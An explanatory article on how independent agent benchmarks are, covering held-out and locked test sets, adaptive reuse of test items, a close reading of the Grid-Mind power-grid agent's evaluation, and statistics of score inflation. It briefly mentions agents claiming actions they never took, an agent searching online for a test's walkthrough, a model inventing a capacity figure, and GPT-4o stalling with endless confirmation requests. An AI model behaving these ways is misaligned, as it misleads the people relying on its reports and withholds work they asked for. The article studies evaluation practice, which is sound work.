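# Independence of agent benchmarks: locked test sets, blinding and adversarial prompts written by outsiders

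## What does an agent benchmark measure, and when is it independent?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for measuring how well an AI agent does some kind of work, such as booking travel, repairing software or running studies of a power grid. The agent's developers run it on the tasks and publish the percentage it completes successfully. Buyers, regulators and other researchers tend to read that percentage as a forecast, expecting an agent that solved 90% of the test tasks to solve about 90% of their own. The forecast's accuracy depends largely on facts that aren't in the percentage, such as who wrote the tasks and whether the developers could see them while building the agent.

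### From a model to a score

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act in steps: it calls a tool, such as a database search, reads what comes back, and chooses the next step. That software is the harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to a draft horse, which has plenty of power but moves no cart until someone fits the tack. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. That takes in the written instructions, the tools, the memory and any rules that route certain requests down certain paths. (Testers also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is a separate program that puts an agent through a test and collects the results.)

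Suppose a town library puts an agent on its website and gives it three tools. One looks up a reader's loans, one checks whether anybody else has reserved a book, and one renews a loan. A test task, or item, might be "Please renew the book I have due on Friday." Before the run, the testers set up a dummy database in which this reader has two books out, one due on Friday, and nobody has reserved either. The harness gives the model the request, the library's instructions and the tool descriptions. The model calls the loans tool, and the harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then finds the book due on Friday, checks for reservations, calls the renewal tool and replies to the reader, and the harness ends the run. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness by these same jobs of determining what the model sees, how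 its actions take effect and when the run stops.

Someone then has to decide whether the run succeeded. The agent's reply is poor evidence, because a model can write "I have renewed your book" without having renewed anything. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, therefore separates the transcript (the full record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the world when the run ends). For the library, the outcome is the due date in the dummy database. A scoring rule could instead check that the agent called the right tools in the right order, but the Anthropic engineers found such checks too rigid, since agents often reach a correct result by a path the test's designers had not anticipated. Checking only the outcome can also pass a faulty agent. An agent that never looks for reservations would pass the Friday item, because that item has no reservations.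 A careful tester would add a twin item in which another reader is waiting for the book and the correct outcome is no renewal.

A suite is a collection of such items together with the scoring rule. Model output varies from run to run, so testers often run each item several times, and the score is the average over all runs and items. This score describes the model and the harness together. If the developers rewrite a line of the instructions, they have, strictly speaking, a different agent, and the old score does not apply to it.

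The harness also makes agents unusually easy to fit to a test. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can program knowledge of the test items straight into an agent, whereas a bare model can only pick it up from its training text. It adds that a lookup table could in principle get full marks on many agent benchmarks by matching each request to a stored answer. A routing rule that someone wrote with three of the test items in mind is much harder to spot than a lookup table.

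### The score and the success rate

Suppose the agent succeeds on thirty-six of the forty items in the library's suite. The 90% success rate describes its performance on those forty items. But the librarian wants to know what share of next year's renewal requests the agent will handle correctly, and none of those requests exist yet.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. The usual way to connect the two is to assume, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does, that the test questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population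 of questions. Opinion polls work the same way, using the answers of a thousand people to estimate the views of the electorate.

An agent's benchmark score is meaningful only if the benchmark's designers say which population of requests it covers, just as pollsters have to say which electorate they are polling. For a library agent, somebody could sample "renewal requests that readers type into the website in English", but hardly "anything a reader might want". Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, warn that even defining a good population is often tricky, and that populations change over time. For example, a library that starts lending laptops will get requests that its old test suite did not contain.

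For a stated population, the score is a fair estimate of the agent's future success rate only if two conditions hold. The first is that the developers settled the agent's final form without reference to the test items. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a score on reserved data is accurate only when the model is independent of that data, and that a team breaks this independence as soon as it changes the model because of an earlier score. This can happen without any dishonesty. Repeated testing predictably pushes the score up, because developers keep the changes that help. How far it can rise depends on the size of the test and the number of tries, among other things.

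The items must also resemble the future requests, so that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. Evaluators call this external validity. The library's agent may score 90% on forty polite, complete sentences about single books but do worse when readers type "extend all pls" and forget their card numbers. That can happen even if the developers froze the agent a month before anyone wrote the items.

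These two requirements can fail separately, and the percentage doesn't show whether either has. Error bars don't help much, because they account only for chance in which items were sampled. A few unusually easy items can shift the result on a test of forty, but not on a test of four thousand. The calculation also assumes that the items were sampled at random. If the developers spent months adjusting the agent against all four thousand items, the margin of error will be narrow, but the estimate may still be well off.

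A suite that developers write for themselves can still be useful. The Anthropic engineers advise teams to start with twenty to fifty simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to keep changing the agent until it performs well on them. They also argue that the people closest to the users are best placed to define success. This is sound advice for building an agent, and items from real failures may resemble future requests better than anything a stranger could invent. The final score then shows that the agent now handles the problems its developers knew about, but it is a weak estimate of how the agent will do on others, because the developers shaped the agent around the items in the suite.

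### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the standard precautions are meant to keep the agent's final form independent of the test items. In machine learning, developers build a system with a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version on a test set they have not seen. With agents, "training" has to be read broadly. An item that a developer reads while writing the harness's instructions is a training item, even if the model's weights never change.

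Hardt and Recht describe what may have been the first split between training and test data. Woody Bledsoe took handwriting samples from fifty people, built a character recogniser with the samples from forty of them and tested it on those from the other ten. He divided the writers and not just the letters, so the test measured how well the recogniser worked on new people's handwriting.

An item is held-out if it played no part in building or choosing the agent. A locked test set is stricter, because somebody seals it before development begins and opens it once, to test an agent that the developers have frozen. Contamination is any route, other than the ability being measured, by which information about the test reaches the agent. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the effect to a weaker student who crammed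 for an exam outscoring a stronger one who did not. Agents can also contaminate a test while they are taking it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for cases in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a published walkthrough.

An internal test is one that the agent's own developers write and run, and an external test is one that someone else controls. In a blinded test, a named party lacks information that could bias the result. The party must be named because "blinded" alone could mean that the developers could not see the items, that the graders could not see whose agent they were grading, or both.

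NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes an external, blinded testing programme that the institute launched in July 2026. Outside organisations supply unreleased datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment as a neutral third party. The developers learn their scores without getting the data. The programme started small, with three tests and results from one model, and it evaluates models, not specifically agents.

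An adversarial prompt is an input chosen because it is likely to make the agent fail. Testing an agent with such prompts is commonly called red-teaming. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines red-teaming as adversarial probing to find vulnerabilities. It leaves red-teaming out of scope as a different kind of evaluation from the capability tests it covers. The separation makes sense because an agent's failure rate on adversarial prompts does not estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use, and a low failure rate in ordinary use is little reassurance if attacks are expected.

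### Four properties that people run together

When developers call a test "independent" or "separate", they may mean that its items are worded differently from the ones they built with, or that the items came from a different source, such as another library's enquiry desk instead of the same list of task types. They may also mean that the developers had not seen the items before the agent was final, or that someone else wrote them. A test can have any one of these properties without having all of them, and comparing the two sets of items reveals only the first.

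Suppose the developer of the library agent built it using forty requests, including "Please renew the book I have due on Friday", and now writes a new test that includes this item: "My copy of *Middlemarch* has to go back in two days. Could I keep it longer?" A program that looks for shared phrases finds none, but the new item comes from the same list of task types and calls for the same steps with the same three tools. The developer has also seen the item, and wrote it with the agent's abilities in mind, perhaps without noticing. If the developer never considered that a parent might have the same picture book out on two children's cards, the agent has no instruction for that case and the test has no item for it, so the test cannot reveal the gap.

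The wording is new and the other three properties are missing. That distinction bears directly on how to read the published evaluation of the power-grid agent Grid-Mind (February 2026). Other combinations are possible too:

| A test for the library's agent | Different wording | Different source | Unseen by the developer | Written by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rewrites the old items in new words | Yes | No | No | No |
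| A contractor writes items from the developer's list of task types and keeps them sealed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer downloads another library's suite and consults it while building | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another library seals a set of its own readers' requests, and one happens to match an old item word for word | Not entirely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row is a problem for anyone who relies on comparing text. It fails a strict check for shared wording, because people can ask for the same thing in the same words, but it is still the best evidence in the table about how the agent handles requests its developer did not foresee. Independence is less clear when a developer has a language model generate a thousand items and doesn't read them. The developer hasn't seen the items, but their prompt determined what kind of items they would be.

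Some kinds of independence can make a test worse, though. If the claim is only that the agent handles renewals at this one library, the best test is a sealed random sample of this library's own requests, and items from a university library abroad would make the estimate worse. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out items should differ from those used to build it. Unseen requests from the same source are enough for a claim about a narrow, stable set of requests. An agent that should keep working when the website changes needs test items that include such changes, and one that should handle any library task needs to be tested on whole tasks its developers never built for.

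## What did the Grid-Mind evaluation test, and what did it leave open?

Before a solar farm or a data centre can connect to a power grid, engineers have to check that the grid can take it. This check, a connection impact assessment, takes a lot of skilled work, and in 2023 more than 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage were waiting in American connection queues. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes an agent meant to automate the assessment. Shamseldein, an engineer at Ain Shams University in Cairo, is the paper's only author. (GridMind, without the hyphen, is a different power-grid agent by other researchers.)

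### From a request to a decision

A developer might type "I want to connect a 50-megawatt solar farm at bus 14." A bus is a point on the network where lines, generators and loads meet. Grid-Mind has to extract the bus number, the amount of power, the type of connection and whether the plant connects through an inverter, as solar farms do. The language model (DeepSeek-V3 in the main test) receives the request with descriptions of eleven tools and can call them for up to five rounds before it replies.

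The most important tool runs the assessment. It simulates the grid with the new connection in normal operation, then repeats the simulation with one piece of equipment out of service at a time. For plants with inverters, it can also simulate the seconds after a fault and estimate whether the grid is strong enough at the bus where the plant connects. Conventional simulation software calculates the voltages and line loadings, the tool applies fixed criteria to these results to produce a recommendation, and the model explains the result.

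The harness also contains two rules that act before the model sees a request. One sends questions about the maximum capacity of a bus straight to a search tool. Shamseldein added it because another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered such a question with "approximately 127 MW" without running any simulation, when the real limit was 3.9 MW. The other rule, which greatly affects the final score, checks for missing details and returns a request for clarification if it finds any.

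### Two sets of scenarios

Shamseldein used two test suites. The benchmark has fifty scenarios, all set on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network with 54 generators. Some scenarios are complete requests, some leave out a necessary detail, and others ask about earlier results or theory.

The other suite is a training set, used to improve the agent. It has 56 scenarios on four test networks of different sizes. The harness scores each reply, giving half the weight to the choice of tool, 35% to the content and 15% to the format. A language model then reads the scenarios that scored below a threshold and writes short "lessons" from them, which the harness adds to the agent's instructions in all later sessions.

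Shamseldein kept the suites apart so that the lessons would not contaminate the benchmark. A program compared the 61 different user messages in the benchmark with the 72 in the lesson suite and found none in common. This rules out lessons drawn from the benchmark's exact messages, but not from similar requests in different words. The recipe for generating lesson scenarios includes requests with missing details, complete requests and follow-up questions, all of which are also benchmark categories.

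### What the 84% counts

On 23 February 2026, Grid-Mind chose the right tool in 42 of the 50 benchmark scenarios, or 84.0%. A scenario also counts as correct if the agent rightly calls no tool, for example when it should ask a question first.

The agent also scored 100% on parsing, so every detail it extracted from a request matched the correct value. But this score excludes scenarios in which the agent only asked for clarification, and Shamseldein reports it for only three categories, containing 22 of the 50 scenarios. An agent that asks a needless question instead of extracting the details loses a point for tool selection but none for parsing.

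Neither measure covers the whole task. An agent that called the right tool and then misreported the result would still pass on tool selection. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) uses a stricter standard, giving a full pass only if the numerical answer is right and the agent's record shows that it ran the required study on the required state of the grid.

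Shamseldein also ran two other models on the eight fully specified benchmark requests to connect a load. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right tool in five, as DeepSeek-V3 had. GPT-4o scored zero because it repeatedly produced confirmation requests and never started an assessment. DeepSeek-V3 had been the main model in the lesson loop, so the harness may suit it better. Alternatively, GPT-4o may be more cautious, but eight requests are too few to tell which explanation is right.

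### The run before the 84% run

Grid-Mind had already been scored on these fifty scenarios before the run that gave 84%. Shamseldein reports part of an earlier run, in which the agent correctly handled only two of the fifteen requests that were missing a detail. It should have asked for the detail, but one failure Shamseldein describes from development was starting an assessment with assumed values. For example, if nobody had specified the type of connection, an earlier version could treat it as a load.

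Shamseldein then tightened the clarification rule. The agent no longer assumed a type, and it asked for missing details in response to more of the capacity questions. On a rerun of the same fifteen requests, it got them all right. The 84% came from a full run of the fifty scenarios after that rerun.

The table gives the results as counts, worked out from the published percentages.

| Kind of request | Scenarios | Correct before the change | Correct in the 84% run |
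|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, connecting a load | 8 | Not reported | 5 |
| Complete, connecting generation or storage | 8 | Not reported | 6 |
| Bus missing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Amount of power missing | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Type of connection missing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Clarification, then assessment | 6 | Not reported | 5 |
| Question about an earlier result | 5 | Not reported | 5 |
| Edge case, such as an invalid bus | 4 | Not reported | 2 |
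| Theory question | 4 | Not reported | 4 |
| Total | 50 | Not reported | 42 |

The paper doesn't give the earlier total, but the table allows an estimate. The change added 13 correct answers among the requests with missing details. If the other 35 results stayed the same, the earlier total was 29 of 50, or 58%.

The 58% figure assumes that scores in the other categories didn't change between the two runs. The agent may have started lower, because other changes to the code may have raised those scores. It may also have started higher, because a stricter rule can make an agent ask unnecessary questions. Shamseldein attributes most of the remaining errors on complete requests and edge cases to this kind of caution, and an earlier, less cautious version may have got some of those right. Even if the earlier version had been right on all 35 of the other scenarios, its total would have been 37,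 or 74%. So the score on these fifty scenarios rose by at least ten percentage points, and by 26 if the assumption holds.

The change was a good one, because a grid engineer would much rather have an agent that asks what is being connected than one that guesses. The recheck shows that the new rule fixed the failures it was meant to fix, but it can't show how well the rule works on requests that Shamseldein hadn't seen. The rule runs before the language model does, so the fifteen correct answers mostly show that the code can detect a missing detail in fifteen known requests. Someone else might leave out the same detail in a sentence that the code treats as complete.

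Without those fifteen scenarios, the agent scored 27 of 35, or 77%. That isn't an unbiased estimate of future performance either, because the developer could see all fifty.

Shamseldein doesn't say whether the poor benchmark result prompted the tighter rule, and the problem may have been found elsewhere in development. This makes little difference to how the score should be read, because the developer had a result on the benchmark, changed the agent, checked the change on the same items and then reported a new total that included them. This is adaptive reuse, so the benchmark served at least partly as a validation set. The search for shared wording could not have detected it, because that search compared the two suites with each other, while the information passed from the benchmark to the agent through its developer.

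The agent scored roughly 58% with a known defect that Shamseldein has since repaired, so that figure is not the repaired agent's true success rate. The true rate could be close to 84% or well below it, and a sample of fifty would leave several points of uncertainty even if nobody had looked at it before.

### The run with frozen lessons

On the lesson suite, Grid-Mind passed 49 of 56 scenarios (87.5%), with an average score of 89.3 out of 100 and 24 lessons in its store. In a separate run, Shamseldein froze the lessons so that the agent could not gain new ones during the test, and it passed 55 of 56 with an average of 93.1.

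Shamseldein correctly presents the frozen run as evidence from beyond the fifty-scenario benchmark. But the agent's lessons, though frozen before the run, came from failures on the suite used in that run, so the score of 55 of 56 is close to a training score. If a lesson about asking for the connection type was written because the agent failed to ask in one scenario, it will help when that scenario is repeated. The result shows that the agent can handle the suite with its lessons in place, but it is much weaker evidence about scenarios that played no part in writing those lessons.

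The two runs also do not show how much the lessons helped. Shamseldein warns that their scores are not directly comparable, and reports no run of either suite with the lessons removed. The benchmark would have been a natural place to compare a run that used the lessons with one that did not.

An experiment on another agent shows why the comparison is worth making. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) tested short written lessons on a small open model whose weights stayed fixed. One lesson for tool-use tasks passed screening with an estimated gain of 4.9 percentage points on the sixty tasks used to select it. On 240 held-out tasks, the agent did 0.3 points worse with the lesson than without it, with a margin of error of a little over three points either way. The example is imperfect because the lesson's writer had not seen the agent's failures, and an audit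 found faulty scoring in most of the tasks. Still, the gain on the selection tasks was a poor guide to performance on new ones.

In the same study, lessons written from failures did carry over to 2,997 sealed customer-service decisions, raising accuracy from 70.3% to 80.9%. However, the model that wrote the lessons already had the rules the agent was supposed to follow, and Mitra and Saluja found no demonstrable improvement from the lessons in complete customer-service conversations.

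*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers let agents write themselves tools and notes after playing games such as chess and Go, then scored them separately on the games they learned from and on held-out games. One of the strongest agents, running on Claude Fable 5, went from 37.5% to an average of about 73% on held-out games in the harder chess setting. For agents that improved this much, held-out gains broadly followed training gains, but gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Other agents barely improved.

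Grid-Mind's lessons may well help it with new requests. Its score of 55 out of 56 doesn't show whether they do, because an agent whose lessons worked only on the scenarios that produced them could get the same score.

### The "adversarial-like" slice

Shamseldein labelled 24 of the 56 lesson-suite scenarios "adversarial-like" and treated the other 32 as ordinary controls. The 24 include:

- demands for a particular output format
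- questions about hypothetical changes
- switches from one tool or simulation program to another
- requests that test the limits of the grid fixes the agent can simulate
- follow-up questions about maximum capacity
- familiar requests in different words

These are reasonable things to test because real users will do all of them. But they are mostly awkward requests, and Shamseldein does not describe anyone searching for inputs that would make this particular agent fail. The paper names no outside writer, describes a generator that produces the conversations, and lists prompts from outsiders as future work. This suggests that the slice came from the author or from software the author set up.

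In the frozen run, the agent passed all 24 adversarial-like scenarios and 31 of the 32 ordinary ones, with nearly equal average scores of 93.3 and 92.9. The slice meant to stress the agent was no harder than the controls. The agent may be equally good at both, but the lessons came from the same suite and may have dealt with whatever made these scenarios difficult. The slice also includes questions about maximum capacity, for which Shamseldein's harness already had a rule. Even if an outsider had written the prompts, 24 passes in a row would be too few to rule out a fair number of failures on other prompts.

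In a separate experiment, Shamseldein tested the safeguards against invented numbers by switching off the capacity rule and a check that flags unsupported figures in replies, then giving two models eight capacity questions each. Both models called the right tool every time, and the scanner detected no invented numbers, with or without the safeguards. Because the questions did not provoke the failure, the experiment could not show that the safeguards prevent it, as Shamseldein acknowledges. The safeguards may still be valuable, since DeepSeek-R1 had invented the figure of 127 megawatts during development. Shamseldein leaves tests with larger sets of adversarially reworded questions to future work.

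### What the author disclosed, and later tests by others

Most of this reconstruction is possible only because Shamseldein is open about the paper's methods. He gives results by category, includes the poor scores from before the rule change, says that the full run came after it and describes how the lessons enter the prompt. He also says that an accompanying repository contains the scenario definitions, the program that runs the benchmark and the dated results, but gives no address for it. He posted this first version on 24 February 2026, the day after the reported runs, which left little time for anyone else to test the agent.

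Shamseldein writes that although the two suites share no text, the evaluation "does not yet constitute a blinded third-party benchmark". A fully locked protocol with adversarial prompts from outsiders still needs to be done. The paper lists four other limits. The criteria for the fault and grid-strength stages are rough screening rules, and nobody has checked the agent's numbers against utility-grade studies of large realistic grids. One threshold for judging equipment outages would need adjusting to local planning rules, and the agent can propose only a narrow range of fixes for an overstressed grid.

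Others have since built tests that could fill part of the gap. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) names Grid-Mind as one of the systems it is meant for. The benchmark covers 41 kinds of engineering task, and a program generates new held-out cases from a private random seed, so developers can read how the cases are made without seeing the ones their agents will face. But the first comparison included only three general coding agents, not Grid-Mind. The benchmark would also test something different from Grid-Mind's own evaluation, because each task is a compact calculation with a structured answer, and the agent never has to ask a user for a missing detail.

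In November 2026 Huang and colleagues, who work at a company that builds agents for grid connection, brought together 519 tasks from eight published families of power-system benchmarks. Their own agent scored 99.9%, and Codex CLI, a general coding agent, scored 99.4%. They cite Grid-Mind but did not test it, and their tasks are different, so the gap between these scores and Grid-Mind's 84% does not measure progress. The 84% is also the result of one model and one harness in February, so it does not show what power-system agents can do now. Huang and colleagues complain that several agents in the field have been tested only on their developers' own tasks, which makes them hard to compare. They cite two other systems as examples, but the complaint also applies to Grid-Mind. Their own comparison avoids part of the problem by using tasks that other people wrote, though the company still ran the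 tests itself and most of the tasks were already public.

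## How much can repeated looks at a test raise the score?

Testing several versions of an agent on the same test and publishing only the best score makes the agent look better than it is, even if the versions are equally good. This can add more than ten percentage points on a suite of fifty items, but only about one on ten thousand items. The effect can grow when developers use each score to decide what to change next, and it shrinks when the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same items.

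### One finished agent, tested once

Suppose a developer finishes an agent, and only then does someone draw n items at random from the requests it should be able to handle. The agent's true accuracy is the share of all such requests that it would get right. Its score on the n items will usually be a little off. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often it can be far off:

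P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε. With fifty items and an ε of 0.19, the right side is about 5%, so the score will fall within 19 percentage points of the true accuracy at least about 95% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy, so the interval it gives is conservative. The Wilson interval is narrower because it uses the number of items the agent passed. For an agent that passes 42 of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 71.5% to 91.7%. An agent with a true accuracy of 71.5% would pass 42 or more items only about 3% of the time.

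This interval doesn't apply to Grid-Mind's 84%, because Shamseldein had already tightened the agent's clarification rule and checked it on fifteen of the fifty scenarios. It would apply if he had frozen the agent and then drawn the scenarios at random. Both formulas assume that the agent doesn't depend on which items were drawn, and that assumption fails once a developer changes the agent after seeing them. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that this invalidates the usual confidence bounds, so the interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy.

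### The best of twenty versions

A developer can inflate a score without reading any test items, by testing many versions of an agent and publishing the best result. If twenty versions each have a true accuracy of 70% and take a fifty-item test, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will pass about 41 items on average, or nearly 82%, which overstates its true accuracy by about twelve points.

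A score as high as Grid-Mind's is also much less surprising after twenty tries. A single version with a true accuracy of 70% has less than a 2% chance of passing 42 or more items, but there is a 31% chance that at least one of twenty such versions will.

The table shows the expected best score for different numbers of versions and items, again assuming that every version has a true accuracy of 70% and that errors are independent.

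| Versions tried | 50 items | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 81.6% | 73.8% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 85.3% | 75.1% | 71.1% |

Real versions gain less than this because they tend to fail on the same items. If a new line in the instructions changes the result on only three of fifty items, the two versions' scores can't differ by more than six points. Twenty similar versions therefore give the developer far fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap in 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. If any two versions of the agent agreed that often,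 the expected best score of the twenty would be about 77%. At 95% agreement, it would be about 74%.

Luck can also raise the score without any new versions, because results vary between runs. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, ran twelve models in several harnesses three times each. Rerunning the same model and harness on the same task changed the outcome about 21% of the time. At that rate, a developer who ran an unchanged agent three times on fifty items and reported only the best run would gain about four points on average.

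So far every version has been equally good. When some are better than others, part of the winner's lead is deserved, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that isn't. If the developer compares the candidates on a fresh set of items, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best candidate typically exceeds the average (about 1.87 for twenty candidates). h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from true differences between candidates. If h² is one half, half of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is expected to be real.

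A developer can adopt harmful changes in the same way. Suppose a change to the harness lowers the agent's true accuracy by five points, and the measurement has a standard deviation of five points. The change will appear to help about one time in six. When it does, the apparent gain averages 2.6 points, so the developer adopts the change and records an improvement even though the agent is now worse.

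### When each change depends on the last score

Most developers reuse the test adaptively, as Shamseldein did, which is harder to correct for than preparing twenty versions and then picking one.

If a developer fixes twenty versions in advance, any of them could get a misleading score by chance, so a statistician multiplies the right side of Hoeffding's inequality by twenty. At fifty items, this widens the 95% margin from 19 points to 26. The correction no longer applies if the developer chose the twentieth version because of the first nineteen scores. Mania and colleagues explain that the largest error among k versions tested on n items grows roughly as √(log k / n) when the versions are fixed in advance, but can grow as fast as √(k/n) under adaptive reuse, where later versions depend on earlier scores. Going from 20 versions to 2,000 multiplies the error for fixed versions by about 1.6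 and the worst adaptive error by ten.

Adaptive reuse can do this much damage because every score gives away a little information about the right answers, and a developer can add it up over many looks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to ration that information. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit models repeatedly and follow their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder works like this:

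1. The organiser chooses a step size, say five points.
2. A contestant submits a model, and the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the last announced score by more than five points, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to the nearest five.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the last announced score.

If a contestant's first four models score 62%, 64%, 68% and 72%, the organiser announces 60%, 60%, 70% and 70%. The contestant never learns that the second model did two points better than the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be luck.

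With five-point steps, the announced score can rise only about twenty times, however many models the contestant submits. Between rises the score stays the same, so the contestant could have planned the next few models in advance. This limits the number of possible sequences of models. Blum and Hardt count these sequences and apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once.

Their guarantee concerns the best model so far. After k submissions, with step size η, the probability that the announced score is off by more than ε + η is at most

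exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)log(4k/η) + 1)

With the best choice of η, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of log(kn)/n. That is useful for a competition with a huge test set. For fifty items and twenty submissions, the smallest margin the formula guarantees with 95% confidence is about 87 points, which is too wide to be useful for an agent with a measured accuracy of 84%. Reducing the margin to ten points would take nearly 30,000 items. Hardt's later version of the Ladder adds random noise and makes the error shrink somewhat faster as the test grows, but not by enough to make the guarantee useful for a suite of fifty items.

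These are worst-case guarantees, so a score on fifty items may be off by far less than 87 points. In practice, though, the Ladder can perform badly on small samples. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a dataset of 120 cases with no pattern to find and used a third of the cases to compute the leaderboard score. A contestant who deliberately exploited the leaderboard lowered the reported error to about 0.4, when the true error should have stayed close to 1.

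People who build agents seldom limit the feedback they get from a test. They see the exact score after every run, know which items failed and can read the transcripts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses tests that report results on several criteria instead of a single score, and finds that under some conditions the number of items needed to keep the results valid grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper demonstrates this weakness with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks but does not establish how often it arises in ordinary development.

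### Letting software search for a better harness

Software can now test an agent, diagnose its failures, edit its harness and repeat the cycle without a developer. Repeated looks at a test therefore take little effort, and their effects are easier to study.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies of such methods searched for a better harness on the same benchmark they used for the final score. They tested one of the methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands. They used 45 tasks to search for better harnesses, another ten to choose the best one, and the remaining 34 to test it. On the test tasks, the chosen harness changed the score by +1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini, and the average stayed at 63.2%.

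With 34 tasks and two runs, one attempt is worth about 1.5 points, so each of these changes is roughly the result of a single attempt. The experiment found no gain, but it could easily have missed a gain of several points. If results on these tasks vary between runs as much as they did in *MultiVerse*, each model's change has a margin of error of about eleven points either way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method appears prone to severe overfitting, but these results are too weak to show that. When they let the method search and be scored on all 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose on other tasks.

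They also compared harness search with retrying the tasks using the original harness. Each method had five attempts at every task and could use the task's tests to check its work. Retrying, with any passing attempt kept, solved 82.0% of tasks, against 69.7% for the evolved harness. This comparison favors retrying, which used the tests to pick its answer, while only one attempt counted for the evolved harness. If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts during the harness search succeeded, the search reaches 79.0%, still slightly less than retrying. Someone who counted successes that way would have seen a rise of eleven points and might have credited it to the new harness.

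Without access to the tests, the model had to choose among its own attempts. Repeated sampling then averaged 72.3% and harness search 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for a single attempt with the original harness.

Harness search did much better on long video games with unfamiliar rules. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapted to each game and was scored on that same game, so this is a good result if the aim is to win that game, but it doesn't show that the harness would help with another.

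Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, gave three harness-search programs 200 trial runs each to improve the same agent on twelve hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then tested the improved agents on those tasks plus ten new ones, with two attempts per task. The paper reports results for the original twelve tasks and for all 22, so the results for the ten new ones come from subtraction.

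| Agent | 12 tasks used in the search | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% |
| Improved by GEPA | 70.8% | 35% |
| Improved by Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% |
| Improved by RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% |

GEPA, which in this test rewrote only the agent's prompt, gained eight points on the tasks it had practised on and lost fifteen on the new ones. That loss is only three attempts out of twenty, so it could be chance. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from five lines to 103, the added text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks, and the researchers found what looked like details copied from those tasks. After another 200 runs on all 22 tasks, GEPA's score on them rose from 54.5% to 72.7%, but there were no more new tasks to test whether that gain would carry over.

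Meta Harness edits code instead. It made a general fix to how the agent detects finished commands and handles badly formed tool calls, which helped on the new tasks. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks something the agent could already do. All three authors work at the company it comes from. They rank it first because it did best on the 22 tasks combined, but on the ten new tasks alone, Meta Harness passed one more attempt than RELAI-VCL.

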